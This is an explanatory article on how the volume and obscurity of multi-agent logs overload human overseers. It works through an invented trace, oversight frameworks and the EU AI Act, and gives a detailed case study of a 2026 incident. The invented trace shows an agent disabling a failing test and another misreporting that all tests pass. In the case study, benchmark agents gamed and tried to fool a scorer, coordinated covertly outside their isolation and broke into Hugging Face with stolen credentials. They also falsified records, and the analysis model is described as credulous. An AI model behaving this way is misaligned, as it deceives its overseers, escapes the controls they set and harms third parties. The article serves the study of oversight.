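# Cognitive Overload in Reading Multi-Agent Logs and Incident Reports, and Its Effect on Human Oversight

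## Agent records, their readers and what oversight asks of them

Cognitive overload occurs when a task demands more working memory than a person has. Working memory is the limited capacity to hold and combine information while thinking, and psychologists call the demand on it cognitive load. In the oversight of artificial intelligence, much of that load comes from reading. Companies now run AI systems that work unattended for long stretches, often several at a time. People learn what those systems did mainly by reading their records, which they use to judge whether the work is sound and whether to step in. The records usually contain far more text than anyone can read closely, and much of it was never meant for a human reader.

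### The records

An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal or a browser. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes an agent as having two parts. A language model turns the user's goal into a plan, and an action layer carries out the plan through files, databases and other services. A user who delegates a task therefore also lets the agent decide how to do it. The plan can be based on a misreading of the goal, and the actions can depart from the plan. Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asked for and what an agent did the goal-plan-execution gap.

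They illustrate it with The AI Scientist, a system that Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. Its developers had set a time limit on experiments. When experiments ran over, the system should have made them faster, but it tried to edit the code to extend the limit. A person who looked only at the finished result could easily have missed this.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that run at once and exchange messages, files or assignments, whether or not anyone designed them to. Errors can also arise between agents, such as when one fails to request information it needs or passes on only part of what the next one needs.

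An agent's transcript is the full record of one run. It contains the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it issued), their results and any recorded reasoning. Researchers use the term "chain of thought" for the reasoning that a model writes before it acts or answers. They measure a transcript's length in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and 100,000 tokens of ordinary English come to about 75,000 words, roughly the length of a novel.

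A trace is a structured record of the steps of a run, often across several agents, as a reviewer sees it. A reviewer is anyone who reads agent records to oversee the agents. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, treats "transcript" and "trace" as synonyms in its guidance on testing agents. *Q: What is a trace?* (2025), on hamel.dev, defines a trace as every step across all agents and tools from a user's first request to the final response, and warns that vendors of monitoring software define the word differently. It is useful to distinguish the two terms because a trace can interleave the steps of many agents, while a transcript follows only one.

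The following trace is invented. Agent A is cleaning a table of customer orders, and agent B is testing the software that exports it.

```
14:02:11  A  reasoning    orders has 312 more rows than the ledger. Probably duplicates.
14:02:15  B  tool call    run all export tests
14:02:19  A  tool call    count duplicate rows in orders
14:02:21  A  tool result  309
14:02:48  B  tool result  41 passed, 1 failed: row_count
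14:02:55  A  to B         cleaning dupes in orders, ok on your side?
14:03:02  B  to A         go ahead. switching row_count off for now
14:03:09  A  tool call    delete rows in orders that have no ledger entry
14:03:10  A  tool result  312 rows deleted
14:03:31  A  to user      Removed 312 duplicate orders. All tests pass.
```

The last line contains two errors, though it reads well and nothing in the log looks alarming. First, Agent A found 309 duplicates but deleted 312 rows, because it used different rules for counting and deleting. The other three rows may have been real orders that had not yet reached the ledger. Second, the only recorded test run ended with a failure in a row-count test, which B then disabled. To catch these errors, a reader must remember a number from the fourth line when reading the ninth, and compare a remark of B's with a claim of A's. That is easy enough in ten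 lines, but in a real trace the entries to be compared may be thousands of lines apart.

The last line is a self-report, the message in which an agent tells its user what it did. Anthropic's guidance similarly distinguishes an agent's report from the outcome. In its example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. So even a complete transcript may not show whether the agent did what it reported, and somebody has to check the orders table.

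If the lost orders cause enough damage, someone may write an incident report, a document that reconstructs a failure, including its causes and consequences, for readers who were not there. Those readers don't have to go through the transcripts, but they depend on what the report's author found and thought worth including.

### Four kinds of reader

People come to these records with different decisions to make. The times below are rough.

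| Reader | What this reader must decide | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of a live run | Whether to let the agents continue, redirect them or stop them | Seconds to minutes, while the agents keep working |
| Reviewer of finished work | Whether to accept, correct or reject the result | Minutes to hours, often with more results waiting |
| Incident investigator | What happened, why, and what else the agents affected | Days to weeks |
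| Outside reader, such as a regulator or journalist | Whether the account is credible and what should follow from it | Hours to months, often without the transcripts |

People who supervise agents live have to deal with interruptions. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report on a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. One working group considered a person who remotely oversees a fleet of self-driving cars. This person does not watch every car but responds when one escalates a critical situation. Each request interrupts other work, and before taking over, the person needs to know which vehicle it is, where it is, why it needs help and what the options are. Someone who supervises a dozen agents is in much the same position when asked to approve a deletion.

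Reviewers of finished work can reread it and run checks, but by then any deletion has already happened. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, biologists and computer scientists run agents on prepared tasks and examine the outputs, traces and logs afterwards, rather than watching continuously. They check whether a scientist would accept the method. Some results that looked complete turned out to rest on a shortcut or on misaligned data. But this team exists to test agents, and few reviewers have as much time for each task. Passi and Singh concede that agents lose much of their practical value if people have to review every action.

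Investigators at least know that something went wrong, so they have some idea what to look for. They can still have far too many records for the number of staff. After agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three people had to make sense of about 1,300 transcripts. Outside readers have the most time but the least access. A regulator with legal powers may obtain the underlying records, but a journalist usually has only the incident report and whatever else the company releases.

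Most research on human oversight concerns the first of these people. Langer and colleagues define oversight as monitoring and intervening "typically at runtime". Their working group on human factors raised auditors and others who come later mainly as an open question, and suggested that they need different tools. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers study many cases and redesign the system, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. Reviewers and investigators supply much of what systemic oversight needs, but the scheme does not include the journalist.

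### A chain of four steps

To oversee an AI system effectively, a person must notice that something is wrong, understand what it means, decide what to do, and act while acting still helps. Gaube and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening, and they judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. If any step fails, oversight fails. Passi and Singh therefore object to designs that treat a pause button as sufficient oversight, because the button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

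Overload can cause a failure at any step in the chain. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which an overseer gathers cues until they justify intervening, and they note that monitoring suffers when cues are hidden, delayed or fragmented across systems. In the invented trace, the important cue, the number 309, is clearly visible. A supervisor with one window open might stop at it, but a supervisor with thirty open probably wouldn't.

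Even a reader who notices the number won't see that 309 and 312 conflict without knowing what agent A was counting and what it deleted. Limits of memory and attention make it hard to combine several facts at once, so readers rely on prior beliefs instead. Someone who has watched agent A complete a hundred jobs without problems will probably assume that the three extra rows have an innocent explanation. Passi and Singh argue that, for this reason, highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones.

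The reader must then decide whether to stop A, which would also delay B, perhaps for a false alarm. A queue of other requests makes approval the easiest answer. Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward accepting AI output quickly over engaging with it critically. An overloaded reader with such a target can easily approve the deletion without being particularly careless.

Even a correct decision can come too late. In the trace, 48 seconds pass between the count and the deletion. A reader who takes a minute to work out the discrepancy cannot stop the deletion, and the data can be recovered only if there is a backup.

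Gaube and colleagues synthesized their framework from earlier research and did not measure how often each step fails. They tried it out on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics by filling in a template for each. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. None of the four cases centered on reading the logs of many agents, although Gaube and colleagues expect the demands on overseers to grow in multi-agent systems.

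### What the overseer needs

Langer and colleagues name four requirements for a person to get through all four steps: epistemic access (the overseer can know what matters about the situation), causal power (the overseer can change what happens), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Their list builds on an earlier one in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024).

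Whether a person meets these requirements depends on three sorts of conditions:

- Human conditions include training, motivation, workload, cognitive biases and situation awareness, meaning an accurate grasp of what is going on.
- Technical conditions include how the system displays its activity, which tools help to detect errors, and how a handover to a person works.
- Contextual conditions include the time and resources that an organisation provides and the clarity of roles and duties.

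Overload mainly reduces epistemic access, which is the reader's ability to know what happened. A reader can have permission to open every transcript and still know less as the company adds agents. Langer and colleagues classify workload as a human factor, but for readers of agent records most of its causes are technical or contextual, and training the reader doesn't change them. These causes include how many agents run, how the trace presents their steps, and how much time the schedule allows for reading.

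Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. On this view, a well-meaning reviewer who signs off on records too long to understand is not morally responsible for what the records contain, though their employer may disagree. Passi and Singh call people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they are better placed to take the blame for harm than to prevent it.

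### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has written human oversight into law. Its AI Act, a regulation of 2024, imposes special duties on "high-risk" AI systems, among them certain systems for hiring, border control and the courts. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversight:

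- to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies;
- to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much;
- to interpret its output correctly;
- to decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- to intervene, or to halt it safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure.

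The list covers every step from noticing to acting, which is more than most discussions of a "human in the loop" cover, but it gives little detail on how to carry out those steps. According to a legal talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the Act has few specifications for technical design and leaves it mainly to the provider, the company that develops the system, to determine suitable measures. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 14 sets no limit on how much one person may have to read or how many systems one person may watch. It specifies a number of people only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police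 and border authorities.

The AI Act mentions automation bias, a psychological concept that is unusual in a statute. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal implications and find that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers. The provider's duty is to enable awareness of the bias. This may not help an overloaded reader much, because a person can know about automation bias and still lack the time to check a self-report against the transcript. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly argues that a rule can guarantee that somebody is able to intervene, but not that this person can still tell whether intervention is warranted.

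Article 14 also covers only systems in use, so in practice it applies to the person supervising the system live. As the legal talk points out, examining output after someone contests it is oversight only in a wider sense. The duties to report incidents are elsewhere in the Act. Many multi-agent systems, such as a group of coding agents inside a software company, will not count as high-risk. The lawyers at the seminar were unsure whether the Act permits highly autonomous systems in high-risk settings at all.

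None of these oversight duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation signed on 8 July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

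## Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts: the Hugging Face case of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found that they could exchange messages through a shared software repository, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Within hours they had worked out how to generate any flag without attacking anything. They wrongly assumed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject such a flag, so they spent the next days trying to learn how the scoring worked and how to fool it. On 11 July about 700 of them attacked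 Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about the scorer. Hugging Face locked them out two days later.

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven questions that they had agreed with OpenAI, including what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The visit was planned for two days on site but lasted six. According to The Indian Express, the researchers could study the logs only inside OpenAI's San Francisco offices, where they stayed until ten each night.

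Nine OpenAI researchers answered their questions at some length, but the quantity of text remained the main difficulty.

### The material

The records came in two parts, the first of which was a copy of the message board. OpenAI copied about 20 million entries from the section of the repository that held the board, and some 1.2 million of them began with "zz", the agents' usual sign for a message. Most of these were fragments of files, because agents cut large files into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post them. After reassembling the pieces, the investigators counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and they think they missed a few thousand more. They decoded about 4,500 of the files but ran or inspected far fewer.

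The second part was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each with the agent's unedited chain of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. OpenAI withheld more exact figures as intellectual property. The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions.

A rough calculation shows what it would take to read the transcripts once, without the message board.

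| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | 1,300 | Count by Wijk and colleagues |
| Tokens per transcript | 3 million | Assumption, since "many millions" is all that is public |
| Words per token | 0.75 | Rule of thumb for ordinary English |
| Reading speed | 238 words a minute | Typical speed for silent reading of English non-fiction |
| Total length | About 2.9 billion words | 1,300 × 3 million × 0.75 |
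| Time for one reading | About 205,000 hours | Total length ÷ 238 ÷ 60 |

A single transcript takes 158 hours to read, or roughly a month of full-time work. Reading all 1,300 would take one person about 107 years at 1,920 working hours a year. If the three investigators had each read for sixteen hours a day on all six of their days, together they would not have finished two transcripts.

These assumptions could be far off. Code and command output do not convert to words as neatly as English prose does, and a reader could skip much of them. But 238 words a minute is a speed for connected prose, and a person would read an agent's clipped notes about an unfamiliar system more slowly. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts are as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. At 75,000 words a novel, that is about a quarter of the total above, but it would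 still take one person 27 years to read.

A model reads much faster than a person. By the last visit, OpenAI had raised the investigators' limit to 400 million tokens a minute, and at that rate one pass over 3.9 billion tokens takes about ten minutes. But no model can hold that much text at once. Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, pointed out that a single analysis agent could take in only a tiny fraction of it.

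There would have been even more text to read if OpenAI had not restricted the investigation, mostly to a single week. The agreed period ended on 13 July, before agents broke into much of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI's own report covers that break-in. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told reporters that it was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was, The Indian Express reported.

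### How they divided the reading

The investigators gave most of the reading to analysis agents, which read and summarise the records of other agents. These ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. The other 95% or so ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. An analysis agent often managed a tree of sub-agents, each of which read part of the text. OpenAI's safety filters for hacking content hindered this work at first, until the company gave the investigators a version of the model without them.

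Their main tool was the classifier sweep. They divided the transcripts into context windows, stretches of text short enough for a model to process at once, and GPT-5.6 Sol searched every window for one kind of behaviour, such as attempts to deceive a person. It listed the relevant entries, explained each in context, and rated its importance from 1 to 5 with a justification. An analysis agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote a document on how common the behaviour was, with the most notable examples. The investigators read these documents when they had time and checked some of the excerpts by hand.

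Wijk and colleagues ran twelve sweeps over the full set. They looked for:

- the attack itself, and other organisations that agents hacked on the way to it;
- communication outside the main board, and attempts to delete or change messages on it;
- large joint projects, team structures, and help for other agents without any benefit to the helper;
- deception of humans, evasion of security checks, tampering with records, and manipulation of the chain of thought;
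- attempts to alert a human.

The sweep for attempts to alert a human shows how much reading this method saves. It reduced about 1,300 transcripts to ten passages, which anyone can read in a few minutes. Some were false alarms, and in the three to six genuine ones an agent briefly considered telling someone but did not. Nobody could read the rest of the text to check what the model had missed, so "very few" is a safer conclusion than "six at most".

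The investigators also checked whether they had the right transcripts. They drew 100 random messages from the board and had an analysis agent search every transcript for the point where an agent wrote each one. In the final set, it found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more it found the probable author but not the action, in some cases because the transcript ended early or had lost a section when the agent's container (the closed environment it ran in) restarted. It found no author for the remaining message. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts recorded a bit over 90% of it.

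This check is well designed because nobody has to understand the messages to use it. It only tests whether an author is in the set, and a person can confirm a match by comparing two short pieces of text.

The investigators had to estimate when each action took place to put events in order. Agents sometimes saw the real time, for instance when they ran a command that printed the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 at one step and 14:10 twenty steps later, the step halfway between would be timed at 14:05, even if one slow command took up most of the ten minutes.

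They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered times that were easy to estimate. They warn that estimates near the beginning or end of a transcript may be wrong by hours, which matters when determining who had an idea first. One result placed an event before the message board existed, and they think this was probably an error of timing or order.

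The investigators sorted the messages on the board in two ways. They used fixed text patterns to pick out types of content, such as questions, results and file fragments. Identifying a message's subject required context, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol select and summarise the most important messages that agents had written and read in each context window. This produced about 110,000 apparently distinct messages, more than the board held. The investigators suspect that the surplus came from duplicates and from messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

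The investigators themselves read many board messages and selected parts of many transcripts, usually parts that an analysis agent had pointed out, along with a few random ones. They also had analysis agents build software for navigating the transcripts, with notes marking key events. Greenblatt wrote that for the most important claims, they tried to make the analysis agents set out their argument and evidence clearly enough for a person to check.

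All this used about $400,000 of API credits (prepaid use of the model), which OpenAI supplied for free. That is a lot for six days of work, but paying people $30 an hour to read everything once would cost about $6 million.

### The first 285 transcripts

The investigators did not start with the full set. OpenAI provided the records in stages, and their understanding changed each time.

| Visit | Transcripts | Board entries | What the investigators understood by the end |
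|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The main types of message, and more about the agents' reasoning, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | The main projects, who coordinated them, and the order of events |

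During the second visit, the investigators began tracing messages to their authors. In a sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the authors of only three of those in their transcripts. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 messages, narrowed them down to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced a quarter of these to an author in the transcripts. After allowing for missed matches, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

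So during the first two visits, the investigators had been studying a non-random minority of what happened. OpenAI had assembled the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. A set chosen this way probably shows the attack better than the days of cheating research that led to it. For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and took every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board's address. There were 1,196 of these, some of them already in the earlier set.

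The investigators corrected some basic misreadings once they had the larger set. "PHASEONE", a word that appears often in the agents' messages and reasoning, was the name of an agent, but they had taken it for a phase of some joint project. Two agents with the same task had used the name, and the second had coordinated much of the cheating. The second agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with it. While the investigators misread the name, they could see the assignments but didn't realise how many came from one source.

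More transcripts also made individual messages easier to understand. A message on the board made little sense alone, but with a nearly complete set of transcripts the investigators could look up what its author had been trying to do and how its readers had reacted. Greenblatt wrote that they learned of this coordinator and the projects' overall structure only on the third visit, and understood many of these things decently only on its final day. By then, Wijk said, they felt conversational in the agents' jargon. But in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra said she still did not understand some of the conventions.

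The third visit might not have happened. On 3 August the investigators had asked for broader data but offered to go ahead with what they had if they could state its limits. OpenAI accepted that offer at first because collecting the rest would take considerable time. The company provided the larger set only after a second draft stated that the transcripts covered a minority of the activity. Without the tracing test, the investigators might have published a confident account based on the wrong 30% of the activity.

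### What the analysis agents got wrong

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. At 500 words a page, a thousand pages take about 35 hours to read once. Delegation had reduced an impossible amount of reading, but what remained was still unreasonable. Wijk and colleagues also often found the pages difficult to understand, and the most important findings did not always stand out.

The authors had no time to read and incorporate much of the output from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures, or from the final sweep on evading security checks. For that last subject, they relied on examples from an earlier run over the 285 transcripts. They also had a model sort messages by project at the last minute, without checking how much context it had received. The model could not reliably tell two kinds of cheating apart, so they merged the categories.

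The analysis agents also made plain errors. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a draft figure, and nobody noticed for some time. Another listed nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also asked an agent to look through all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up when checked, though it did find some real conflicts between agents.

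Sloan, in *Digital pantograph*, describes a less obvious drawback of delegation. A model that reads documents to answer questions returns those answers, while a person who reads them also comes away with new questions. For example, agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of the transcripts, apparently as small tests. An earlier deception sweep missed this, and the investigators ran a sweep specifically for it only after following up on the earlier one.

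Errors of judgment were harder to catch than errors of fact. One agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made it look like a routine test. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the matter, and it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board". This was the message board used by the other attackers, and Albergotti compares the reasoning to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had agreed to the robbery.

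The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Wijk called the machine analysis "very credulous" in remarks published by The Indian Express. People who spend hours reading one agent's reasoning can also pick up its assumptions, but here the same model read nearly everything, so its bias could affect every summary in the same direction. The investigators worry that they judged the agents' deceptions too charitably or overestimated their teamwork.

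The investigators also could not rule out that an analysis agent had misled them on purpose. They noticed no case of this but were not confident that they would have. The transcripts the agents were reading were full of examples of the same model cooperating with other agents in activity it recognised as out of bounds. Mother Jones saw this as part of a wider pattern in which researchers have to trust these models with large responsibilities even as the models go badly wrong elsewhere.

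The logs had to stay in OpenAI's offices, but the investigators did much of their writing elsewhere, so they could not fix some errors. They had lost track of which agent's reasoning one quotation came from. Another agent had agreed under pressure to an experiment that would ruin its chances at its task, and the analysis did not make clear whether the agent had gone through with it. The investigators could have easily settled both questions with the transcripts at hand.

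These problems affect some findings more than others. The figure of about 1,200 agents is fairly secure, because it comes from a plain text search for transcripts that mention the board, and the tracing test suggests that the search missed few of the agents involved. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from a sweep and depends on what the model counted as taking part. The claim about motive has weaker support. Analysis agents labelled the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. They also named a main motive for each agent, which was the scorer in about 60% of cases. The authors had no time to inspect the labels carefully, and they think the line between the two motives is often ambiguous.

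### The investigators' own verdict

Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of their analysis agents' errors and written more useful and better calibrated accounts. They are therefore less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They also write that a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Both judgments are plausible, since a careful human reads transcripts better than the agents do but, at 158 hours each, can cover only a handful in a year.

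Albergotti treats the case as a test of whether people can use AI to keep other AI in check, and concludes that it "came up short", which is somewhat too harsh. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", but he also thinks it established the overall story and gave a pretty good picture of how the agents reasoned on several important questions. The investigators did this in six days, with a model they did not choose and data that kept arriving until their last visit. They got somewhat better results as they revised their instructions to the model. We can't tell from one rushed investigation how much of the trouble came from the model and how much from the rush.

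Greenblatt's larger worry is that incidents are getting harder to understand faster than models are getting better at helping people understand them. He lists several things that made this case easier than later ones may be. The agents reasoned and communicated in natural language. There were fewer of them, doing less, than he expects in future incidents. They were not generally much more capable than people, and the investigators had no strong reason to expect their own analysis agents to try to sabotage the work. The first condition held only loosely, since the investigators needed most of their six days to learn to read some of the agents' messages.

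## Why the records of many agents are hard to follow

The events were hard for investigators to follow partly because hundreds of agents worked at the same time and made up some of their own language. The rest of the difficulty came from OpenAI's records, which had gaps and didn't give times for individual actions. Better logging software would improve the records but leave the events just as complex.

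### Length and repetition

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that the record of one long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any given failure. Readers need some idea of what went wrong before they can tell which parts to skip. Agents that communicate also produce more text than the same number of isolated agents, because each agent's transcript includes the messages it reads. If ten agents read one message, it can appear in eleven transcripts, the sender's and each reader's.

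Much of the text in these records is repetitive. Suppose an agent checks every 30 seconds for eight hours whether a test program has finished. It writes 960 lines, of which 959 read "running" and one reads "running, 4 tests skipped". Someone scrolling through them will probably miss the one that mentions skipped tests.

Sometimes the important information in a log is a missing entry, which a reader won't find by scanning for unusual lines. In the Hugging Face case, an agent called NEWSIG set up a script that posted to the message board at regular intervals, so that if the posts stopped, other agents could tell that its container had restarted.

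Repetition is also a poor warning sign, because agents sometimes repeat steps and still succeed. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that reached the correct final answer despite several faults. A coordinating agent asked a worker to name notable American character actors and got "Charlie Chaplin" after four rounds of searching. It asked again and got "Marlon Brando" after four more, and neither answer helped. Another worker then found the right man by a different route. When the coordinator asked this worker whether the man was an actor, it called him a software engineer in its reasoning but replied "yes".

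### Simultaneous runs

A shared log mixes tasks that may be unrelated. If ten agents write at the same rate, one agent's successive lines are separated on average by nine lines from other agents, and a reader following that agent has to skip those lines while remembering what it was doing. Reading each transcript separately avoids this but hides how the agents affected one another.

A group of n agents contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. Three agents form 3 pairs, ten form 45, and 1,200 form 719,400. Most of the 1,200 agents on the message board probably never dealt directly with most of the others. But each could read every other agent's posts, so an investigator cannot rule out influence between two agents without checking.

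A reader also needs to know the order of events. Suppose agent A reads a settings file and then reports that the settings are correct, while agent B changes one of them to a wrong value. If B made the change before A read the file, A misread it. If B made the change between A's reading and A's report, the report was already out of date when A sent it. If B made the change after the report, A was right at the time. The logs contain the same three lines in each case, and without timestamps a reader cannot tell whether A made a mistake.

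The number of possible orders grows quickly as logs get longer. Two logs of ten events each can be combined in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 different orders, even if the reader knows the order within each log. A third log of ten events raises the number to about 5.6 trillion. In practice, many of these orders are impossible because an answer must come after its question. Many events also have no effect on one another, so their relative order doesn't matter, but the reader still has to work out which events affect others.

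### Messages written for other agents

The first message on the board, from the agent that founded it, read `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. "No consumer" meant that the program the agent had to break into discarded the output of the faulty code, so the fault was useless to an attacker. The message doesn't explain any of this. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents understand such messages immediately, and suggest this may be because the agents ran on the same or similar models and had the same or similar tasks. A human reviewer lacks this shared background, so a message that its recipients understand can be obscure to the reviewer even when no agent is trying to hide anything.

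Names cause similar trouble. Two agents on the same task called themselves by the easily confused names 23619E and 23619B. Members of one small team called each other A, B, D and so on, although they had longer names on the board. The agents got confused as well. On 13 July, one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. The investigators did not know at first whether a name always belonged to the same agent, and became more confident only when they could trace messages to their authors. Ordinary words also took on special meanings. For example, a "poisoned" agent had seen its flag by a route that it expected the scorer to reject.

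A reader may need a lot of background knowledge to understand even a harmless message. On the evening of 9 July, for example, an agent called AIC71C created a mailbox, a directory where other agents could leave it messages, and announced this on the board in one unbroken string. The table lists the parts of the string in order and explains them.

| Part of the message | Likely meaning | What the reader needs to know |
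|---|---|---|
| `zzNOTE` | This is a note | Agents listed the board in reverse alphabetical order, so "zz" put messages at the top |
| `AIC71C_TO66040` | From AIC71C to 66040 | 66040 is probably the agent that elsewhere signed as ARVO66040 |
| `OS2113` | Sent at 21:13 | Other messages contain "OS" and four digits that also fit a time of day |
| `created_root_zzMAILBOX_AIC71C_RESET` | I have created a mailbox at the top level | Agents posted messages by creating directories, so a new directory could be a message or a place to put one |
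| `please_post_shim_result_as_child_if_convenient` | Please leave the result of the shim test in it | A "child" is a directory inside another one, and a "shim" is a small program placed between two others, but the message doesn't identify this one |
| `rootlisting14MB` | The top level is getting too long | Any agent that listed the whole board received 14 megabytes of text |
| `HOLD_ours` | Probably: leave ours alone | "HOLD" was a convention for protecting shared things, but "ours" could refer to several |

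Wijk and colleagues explain the mailbox, the child directories and the 14 megabytes. Most of the rest is inferred from other messages, and the shim remains unclear. Even with a full translation, a reader would not learn what came of the request. No agent ever put anything in the mailbox. About five hours later, another agent had the same problem of too many entries and created its own inbox, apparently without having seen the first. Someone who read only the board could easily conclude that the second agent had copied the idea.

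### Distant causes

A conventional program often stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can carry on after a bad decision. Huo and colleagues note that the consequences may become visible only many steps later. When several agents work together, the decision and its consequences may also be in different transcripts.

As far as the investigators could tell, the search for Hugging Face credentials began at about 08:00 UTC on 9 July, when the founder of the board noticed a restricted dataset and asked whether anyone had access. Another agent found working credentials at about 09:40 the next day. At about 04:40 on 11 July, the same agent found the weakness that drew hundreds of others into the attack. A reader who begins with the break-in has to go back almost 45 hours in a different transcript to find the request, which at the time would have looked like any of the many other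 questions on the board.

Failures are often not obvious. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about 75% of failures were silent, meaning that the system finished without an error and produced a plausible answer, and only manual inspection showed that the answer was unusable. Repeating the run may not reveal the cause, because agents can behave differently each time they receive the same task. A second run may succeed for reasons unrelated to the cause the reader suspects.

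### Gaps in the record

The investigators estimate that container restarts erased 3 to 4% of what the agents did after joining the board. A restart also returned an agent's memory to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. After a restart, one agent found messages it had written and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. Its transcript includes this confusion but not the erased actions.

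Another message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after its author's transcript ends. A script the agent had left running in the background posted it. The investigators think the agent was probably still active and the end of its transcript is missing, but the agent may have finished, with only its container still running.

Small gaps matter because reviewers often draw conclusions from what they don't find. If a transcript contains no sign that an agent tested its work, the agent may have skipped the test, or the record of the test may be lost. A reviewer who doesn't know about the gap will naturally assume that the agent skipped the test.

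### What better recording can fix

| Property | Caused by the events | Added by the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Many agents took many steps | One file becomes hundreds of entries, and one message appears in many transcripts |
| Repetition | Agents repeated the same steps | The log displays every identical line |
| Simultaneous runs | Agents really did act at the same time | Single actions have no times |
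| Reliance on context | Agents shared knowledge that they did not write down | A message has no link to the agents that read it |
| Private names | Agents invented names and terms | Authors have no fixed identifier |
| Distant causes | Effects took days and passed through several agents | An action has no link to the request behind it |
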